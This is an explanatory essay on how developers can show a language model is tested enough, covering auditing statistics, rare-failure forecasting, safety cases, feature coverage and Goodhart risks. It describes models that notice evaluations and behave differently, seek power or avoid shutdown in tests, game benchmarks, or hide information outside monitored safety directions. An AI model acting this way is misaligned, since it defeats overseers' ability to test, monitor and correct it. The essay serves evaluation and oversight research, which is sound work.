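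Developers can produce 3 billion answers because language models answer quickly and many copies can run at once. Judging them all isn't feasible, since a person spending one minute on each answer would need about 5,700 years without a break.

Testers who start with some knowledge can do better than even odds, and coverage could in principle supply that knowledge. A consistent record of low failure rates in earlier models with the same kind of coverage would justify a more optimistic starting point, but the coverage studies on language models don't yet provide such a record.

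### Stopping an audit at any time

Auditors of AI systems often look at 10 to 50 cases, choose each one based on the last, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when used this way, because someone who keeps checking the results can stop during a lucky streak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets auditors choose cases and stop in this way.

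The auditor bets against the claim that the model is good enough on every sizeable group of inputs. Suppose the claim is that accuracy is at least 90% in each group, and the auditor bets that it is only 70% in some of them. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case:

- wrong answer: 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3
- right answer: 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

If accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1 after rounding, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the auditor chooses the cases or when they stop. Three wrong answers in a row bring the stake to 27, which refutes the claim at the 5% level.

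In one experiment, the team audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automatic auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations on science questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases.

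Passing is harder to interpret. The auditor places a second bet, against the claim that its strategy will eventually find a failing group. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance on this claim until the auditor has used a preset number of cases. If the auditor wins the bet, the model has passed under this particular strategy. Weak auditors often passed models that did have a failing group. A pass applies to the model as a whole only if the auditor is certain to find any failing group in the long run.

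Coverage fits into this method better than into the species estimates. Auditors may choose the next group however they like, so they can use a list of unexercised features to choose it without invalidating the result. However, the experiments looked for low-accuracy groups that make up at least 5% of inputs, while a safety case may depend on failures that occur once in a million conversations.

### Forecasting from near misses

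In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such rare failures from tests in which nothing went wrong. A prompt that gets a safe answer once might get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a prompt gets an unsafe answer its elicitation probability, and measure it by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

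Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk is concentrated in the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

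For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. A developer could predict this from the first 1,000 prompts, all of which had received safe answers.

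An unsafe answer can also become likely over many prompts even if it is unlikely on each one. If pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt i, the chance of at least one over n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each, that is 63%.

The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In the misuse tests, when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test set sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

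This goes beyond what can be concluded from 3/n because it adds an assumption about the shape of the tail. The assumption held in these experiments, which extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A forecast based on ten values is also sensitive to which prompts were in the test set, and the method gives no margin of error. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests, and that adversaries don't adapt to the model's answers.

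Both this method and the species estimates use rare events to predict rarer ones. A developer who has to choose between them should measure near misses rather than features seen only once, because near misses are evidence about the failure itself rather than about features.

Coverage can still help check the assumption that use resembles the tests. The invoice agent's developers estimated that 2.4% of new conversations would activate a feature that none of their 10,000 tests had activated. They can measure the same percentage after release without judging any answers. If it is 8%, the agent is receiving requests unlike those in the pilot, and neither the 3/n bound nor a forecast from the pilot still applies. A figure close to 2.4% would be weaker evidence that use resembles the tests, because the mix of familiar requests could have changed without activating any new features.

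## What a coverage figure could support in a safety case

The invoice agent's developers have measured coverage, run 10,000 conversations without a failure, and estimated that 2.4% of new conversations would activate an untested feature. To release the agent, they have to turn these results into an argument that a reviewer can check.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is about the whole system in its setting, narrower claims below it are meant to add up to it, and evidence such as test results sits at the bottom. Arguments connect the levels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes them as explaining why the evidence gives sufficient reason to think that the objectives have been met. (Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose models.)

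Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute published an example about hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. This is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even if it had no safeguards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, reproduce the top of the tree, given here in slightly plainer words:

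- Top claim: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- First sub-claim: the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Second sub-claim: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

To support such claims, the developer first identifies risk models, which describe how somebody could cause harm with the language model's help. The developer then uses the risk models to derive proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity, and defines the settings in which the language model will attempt them. Finally, the developer has to connect the results to the claims.

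If the model fails every proxy task, that shows it wouldn't help an attacker, but only if the risk models include every serious route to harm, the proxy tasks are no harder than the real ones, and the settings gave the model a fair chance to show what it can do. At each of these points, the case relies on the claim that the tests were sufficient, which now rests mostly on the developer's own judgement. Barrett and colleagues note that aircraft developers can use DO-178C to determine how much rigour a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI developers have to determine for themselves how much is enough.

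Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. If the case claims that a model can't find flaws in software, a user having found one with its help would rebut the claim. A scoring script that marked correct answers wrong would undermine the evidence. If the testers gave the model ten minutes and an attacker would give it a week, that would undercut the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if every recorded result is accurate.

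Coverage is more useful here for raising defeaters than for answering them. If features related to software flaws stayed inactive while the model failed the proxy tasks, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that the settings did not draw out the skill, and the developer would have to change them and test again. If those features were active throughout, the reviewer still would not know whether the tests had measured the model's full ability, since it may have failed for lack of time or tools.

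Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components and calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each one to be 95% sure of the claim they support. If the claim needs all seven and they are independent, the confidences multiply:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

So each component needs about 99.3% confidence. If six of them reach that level and the seventh, "the tests were sufficient", warrants only 80%, confidence in the claim drops to 77%. Barrett and colleagues caution that this result depends on the argument's structure, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case.

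### How developers argue sufficiency now

Inability arguments are becoming harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones would need other arguments, because models would eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said this was because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability.

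If a model could do serious harm, its developer has to argue that it won't, or that something will stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models and adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Another claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". None of the eight is about how much of the model's internals the tests exercised. Two of the limitations Anthropic lists matter for coverage: models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes, and misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful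 than it expects.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

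The complaint about detection concerns sensitivity, the chance that an assessment would find a problem if there was one. A coverage level would not have answered that complaint, because tests can exercise many features without anyone recognising misalignment in the replies. Running the same assessment on deliberately misaligned models would be a more direct check.

Criticism also comes from traditional safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI present a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at deployment. In aerospace, they write, systems are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing is one step among many. They also criticise the cyber example for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with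 evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. A developer would have to use that argument to defend the tests as sufficient.

Feakins and colleagues reject the idea, which they attribute to Bowen and others, that "testing can stop" once a developer has a compelling safety case. Safety engineers keep evaluating a system until it is decommissioned. On this view, a stopping criterion can only end one phase of testing before release.

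No developer's framework, law or standard appears to set a required level of internal-representation coverage for language models. Developers' safety policies use capability levels as their proxy for risk, according to Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025). A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models called for "risk tiers", again without tying them to coverage. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues found that frontier AI still lacked the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

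### Four claims a developer might make

A developer could cite a coverage result in support of any of these claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

- (a) These tests exercise more varied internal states than those.
- (b) Every region left unexercised has been examined and explained.
- (c) Further tests of this kind are unlikely to find new internal states.
- (d) The model has been tested enough.

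Coverage can support the claim that a new test suite is more varied than an older one. The developer runs both suites through the same model, using the same dictionary, threshold and number of tests, and checks that the ranking holds with a few other dictionaries. After a model update, the developer can repeat the comparison by running both suites through the new model. A reviewer may object that the extra variety is irrelevant to safety. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, harmless prompts raised average neuron coverage more than successful attacks did, so the developer should show which features account for the difference between the suites. The claim would help most where reviewers had already accepted the older suite, or where they suspected the testers of writing many near-identical prompts.

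To explain every gap, the developer needs a register with an entry for each unexercised feature. At 80% coverage of the dictionary's 82,944 features, the register would have about 16,600 entries. At ten minutes each, they would take one person nearly 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work. A large company could fund this, and a language model could draft most of the explanations.

It is harder to know how many explanations are wrong. If a reviewer checks 300 at random and finds no mistake, then by the 3/n rule the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 166 wrong entries. An accurate explanation can also leave out a dangerous behavior. For example, "responds to baroque music" describes what usually activates a feature, but not what the agent does when that feature is active alongside others. Some concepts also have no feature in the dictionary, and so no entry.

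Coverage identifies the unexercised features, but the explanations for them have to support the safety claim. The claim would also be more accurate if it said "every unexercised feature in this dictionary" instead of "every region".

**Few new states to find.** Coverage can also support this claim if the developer gives a number and keeps the words "of this kind". For the invoice agent, the claim would be that about 2.4% of further pilot conversations would activate a feature that none of the first 10,000 had activated. The evidence is a random sample from a stated source, with the units fixed beforehand. Defeaters include templates that make the tests dependent on each other, tests chosen because they raised coverage, and units so coarse that nothing new could appear.

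Reviewers can check the claim with little effort, which is unusual in a safety case. They draw another 1,000 pilot conversations and count those that activate a new feature, without having to judge any answers. The estimate predicts about 24, so if the count is 60, the claim is wrong.

Once the claim is established, the developer's next step is less clear. If ordinary conversations no longer produce new states, the developer could stop testing, but could equally go on to test longer conversations or teams of agents.

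The claim that a model has been **tested enough** depends on its answers as well as its internal states. The developer has to bound the rate of failures that involve only familiar features, show that the judges recognise failures, and show that the tests resemble real use. Whether testing is enough also depends on cost. Feakins and colleagues explain that, under British safety regulation, risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The person responsible for accepting the remaining risk may deploy a system when the cost of reducing that risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The share of features that the tests exercise measures neither the remaining risk nor the cost of reducing it.

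The earlier examples include three defeaters: a confirmation step that the agent never learned, a failure that occurs only when three familiar features appear together, and behaviour that changes when the agent suspects it is being tested. All three are possible at 100% coverage, so raising the coverage level can't rule them out.

A developer who gave each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would be 66% sure that all four held. The evidence on premise 2, that undiscovered dangers use unexercised units, doesn't justify a figure near 90%. A case that testing was sufficient could instead combine tests on realistic inputs with judged outputs, tests for each listed hazard, limits on what the agent may do, and monitoring after release. Coverage could help by showing where those tests were sparse.

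### What to do with an uncovered feature

A coverage report becomes useful when somebody has to act on its entries. The invoice agent's developers might handle three unexercised features like this:

| Unexercised feature | Action | What would reopen the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forged signatures | Add forged invoices to the hazard list and write tests for them | The agent fails one of the tests |
| Chess notation | Record why it can't matter: a person approves every payment to a new account, and the agent can't change approved ones | The company removes the approval step |
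| Medical records | Restrict use: a filter rejects patient files before they reach the agent | The feature activates in use |

The reason given for chess notation relies on a limit outside the model, which holds whatever the feature does to the agent's output. This is a much better reason than "chess is harmless", but it also applies to every other feature that might lead to a payment into an unapproved account. A developer with enough limits of this kind would need the feature list less.

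These actions resemble the avionics resolution step, except that the developers mostly can't remove a feature the way engineers delete dead code. A restriction is also weaker than deactivating code. For example, a filter makes it less likely that medical records will reach the agent, but some may get through under file names that don't identify them, so the developers have to keep monitoring the feature after release.

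Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which list the hazards that developers must mitigate. These logs can be linked to a system that allocates the work, and the entries in the table could go into one. A safety case is meant to last from early development to decommissioning, so developers would need to revisit it after a model update or a change of dictionary.

A team with thousands of gaps to explain also needs to decide which to address first. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, by how likely the doubt is to prove justified, and by how much effort it would take to resolve. Gaps involving forged signatures would rank near the top, and those involving chess near the bottom. A team that stops partway down the list may have used its time well, but it can't claim to have explained every gap.

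### When the level becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Feature coverage is easy to raise. A team that needs to get from 80% to 95% on the dictionary of 82,944 features must activate about 12,400 more. It could look up passages known to activate the missing features, run them as prompts and discard the replies without judging them. Even at one passage per feature, this would take little computation, and the team would reach 95% without learning anything about how the agent pays invoices.

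The team could also raise the coverage figure without changing the tests, by switching to a coarser dictionary, lowering the threshold or reclassifying rare features as dead. Fixing these choices before testing prevents that, but it doesn't stop the team from padding the tests.

To prevent padding, avionics developers may count only tests that come from requirements and whose results someone has checked. A model developer could likewise count only tests that were written for a listed hazard and whose answers someone has judged. Padding would then take as much work as real testing. Coverage would be lower, and many features would have no plausible hazard to justify a test, so the developer would have to allow for this when setting the target.

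An auditor could also measure coverage with a private dictionary trained from a different random seed. Separately trained dictionaries share only some of their features, so passages chosen to fill gaps in the public dictionary might barely raise coverage on the private one. The difference between the two figures would expose this kind of narrow padding. A large amount of varied text would probably raise both figures, so the auditor would still have to look at the tests.

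The problem gets worse if the measure influences training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, devotes a section to the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises the same worry about alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game them. A developer who trained a model to produce particular values on its safety directions could have the same problem. The model might encode the same information elsewhere in its activations, and the directions would then no longer indicate what they did when the developer chose them.

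### A stated rule or an unstated judgement

People who favour coverage can accept these weaknesses and still prefer a written rule to the present situation, where developers decide when they have tested enough. Pistillo reports that critics found the capability thresholds in safety policies loosely defined. Observers could reasonably disagree, for example, about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. He proposes standardised metrics and cites UK government advice that thresholds should rest on observations specific enough for different people to agree on whether a developer has met them.

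METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the evaluators had received extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By contrast, with a frozen dictionary and a fixed count, two parties could hardly disagree about whether a test suite had reached 80% coverage. Writing the rule down before testing also makes it harder for a company to lower the threshold when results disappoint or a release is late.

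Avionics offers some support for this position. A committee set its coverage levels by judgement, without basing them on a failure rate, and they still gave developers and regulators a definite requirement to enforce. Feakins and colleagues are wary of turning flexible safety cases into rigid standards, but they think frontier AI could benefit from an equivalent of safety integrity levels, which set how much risk reduction a system needs.

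Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the field isn't ready for this. She considers companies' current claims about loss of control too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She first wants far more concrete evidence, published so that outside scientists can form their own views. Introducing a precise coverage threshold too early could make matters worse if people took its precision for evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "paper safety" when they become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the developer already wanted to say.

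The case for stated rules is convincing, but it applies equally to rules that don't use coverage. "No serious failure in 10,000 judged conversations drawn at random from the pilot" is just as definite as "80% of features exercised". Meeting it also bounds the failure rate at 0.03% for conversations like those in the pilot, which meeting the coverage rule can't do. A developer who wants a written stopping rule should start with the random-sample rule and add tests for hazards too rare to appear in the sample.

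Coverage could serve as a necessary but not sufficient condition for release. For example, the developer might commit to not releasing the agent while any feature on an agreed safety list remains both unexercised and unexplained. The developer could also publish the list with its explanations, as Cotra's argument for transparency suggests, so that an outside fraud specialist could point out if it omitted forged invoices.
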